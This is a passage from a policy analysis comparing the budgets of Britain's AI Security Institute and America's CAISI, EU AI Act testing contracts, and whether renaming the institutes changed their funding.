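Alongside its general work, AISI studies biological and cyber misuse in some detail. It may spend part of its £120 million advising the new programmes, and the biosecurity laboratory may in turn discover a misuse that AISI's tests missed.

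None of the four main parts of the package funds the enforcement of rules on AI products. The nearest thing in the wider Budget is assurance, in which independent companies check AI systems for the businesses that buy them. HM Treasury set aside £60 million more for a procurement scheme that covers AI security and assurance as well as health and care. techUK points out that the government's plan for an assurance industry still has no budget line of its own. General testing did better than product checking in this Budget, and any programmes that competed with general testing for money were framed around national security.

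### How much larger AISI's budget is

People often cite the British institute (AISI) to argue that the American one (CAISI) is too small. Transformer says AISI has "almost six times" CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. Other comparisons give a ratio of nine or ten to one, mostly because they count different things.

AISI's £66 million a year is about $89 million at $1.35 to the pound. That is 5.9 times the $15 million that Transformer counts for CAISI, which includes half of the loan, and 8.9 times the $10 million appropriation. The first ratio is better for judging what the institutes can do this year, but the second better shows what each government is willing to pay, because the loan is temporary.

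The projected ratio of AISI's budget to CAISI's varies widely with the assumptions used. If Congress granted the $28 million request and AISI's budget stayed the same, the ratio would fall to about three. If AISI received an extra £40 million a year and CAISI stayed at $10 million, it would rise to about 14. An advocate can honestly cite either figure, so readers need to know which years and sums a ratio uses.

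The two institutes also spend money differently. AISI gives grants to outside researchers, while the American government would normally fund university research through NSF. Adding NSF's safety grants to the American total would narrow the gap but not close it, since NSF planned only about $10 million a year for its safety programme. Even NIST's entire AI budget, at $56 million, is smaller than AISI's.

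AISI's larger budget does not fully explain why it has more influence than CAISI. Transformer reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both listed weaknesses AISI had found in their recent models, but none found by CAISI. But AISI's chief technology officer also advises the prime minister, while the White House has made major decisions about frontier models with little input from CAISI.

### Money that followed a product law

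The European Union offers a small test of how a law that regulates AI as a product affects research. The European Commission divided most of its €9 million in contracts for enforcing the AI Act by risk, with separate contracts on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, loss of control and other risks. Another contract was for tools to test AI agents, which evaluators could use for many of these risks.

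As with the research that American vehicle safety law produced, the regulator used the contracts to pay for measurements it needed. They are small compared with AISI's budget, but the EU would have had little reason to offer them without the AI Act. In this one case, legislators extended a product law to general dangers, and the law then added public money for testing general-purpose AI, including work on loss of control. The sum does not include the salaries of technical staff at the Commission's AI Office, which enforces these rules.

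### What a before-and-after comparison can establish

The simplest way to test whether a name affects funding is to compare an institute's budget before and after it was renamed. The American institute's budget was $10 million both before and after. The British institute's budget increased, though the largest part of the increase came 20 months after the change. The British institute was already much larger than the American one when both had "safety" in their names, so the difference between them predates their new names. This weakens one possible explanation for both results, that "security" attracts money and "standards and innovation" does not.

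Too many other things changed at the same time to isolate the effect of the new names. The United States renamed its institute five months after a new president took office with different policies on AI and on science in general. Britain had a different Chancellor by the time of the 2026 Budget. AI models also became far better at hacking during 2026, which would have been a good reason to spend more on cyber defence under any name.

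The Hugging Face attack in July cannot have caused the administration's request for CAISI in April or the House committee's vote in June. It could have influenced the British Budget three months later, particularly the £130 million for cyber defence. The timing is only weak evidence of this, because a government can prepare a programme long before an incident and then use the incident to announce it.

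Comparing programmes within one budget avoids some of these problems, because the president, the year and the state of the economy are the same for all of them. The NIST request is therefore more informative than the change of name. Officials framed AI, quantum science and biotechnology the same way in the request, and only AI gained. Even this comparison covers only what officials asked for, and they may have written the justification after choosing the sums.

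The budgets put a rough limit on how much displacement could have taken place. CAISI's appropriation did not fall while states were passing their chatbot laws, and AISI's budget is rising, so any loss must be growth that did not happen. In the United States this could be large, since Obernolte's figure implies a shortfall of $90 million a year. But Congress had kept CAISI at $10 million since fiscal 2024, so whatever has held its budget down was already doing so before the chatbot lawsuits became prominent and before any state had passed a companion-chatbot law.
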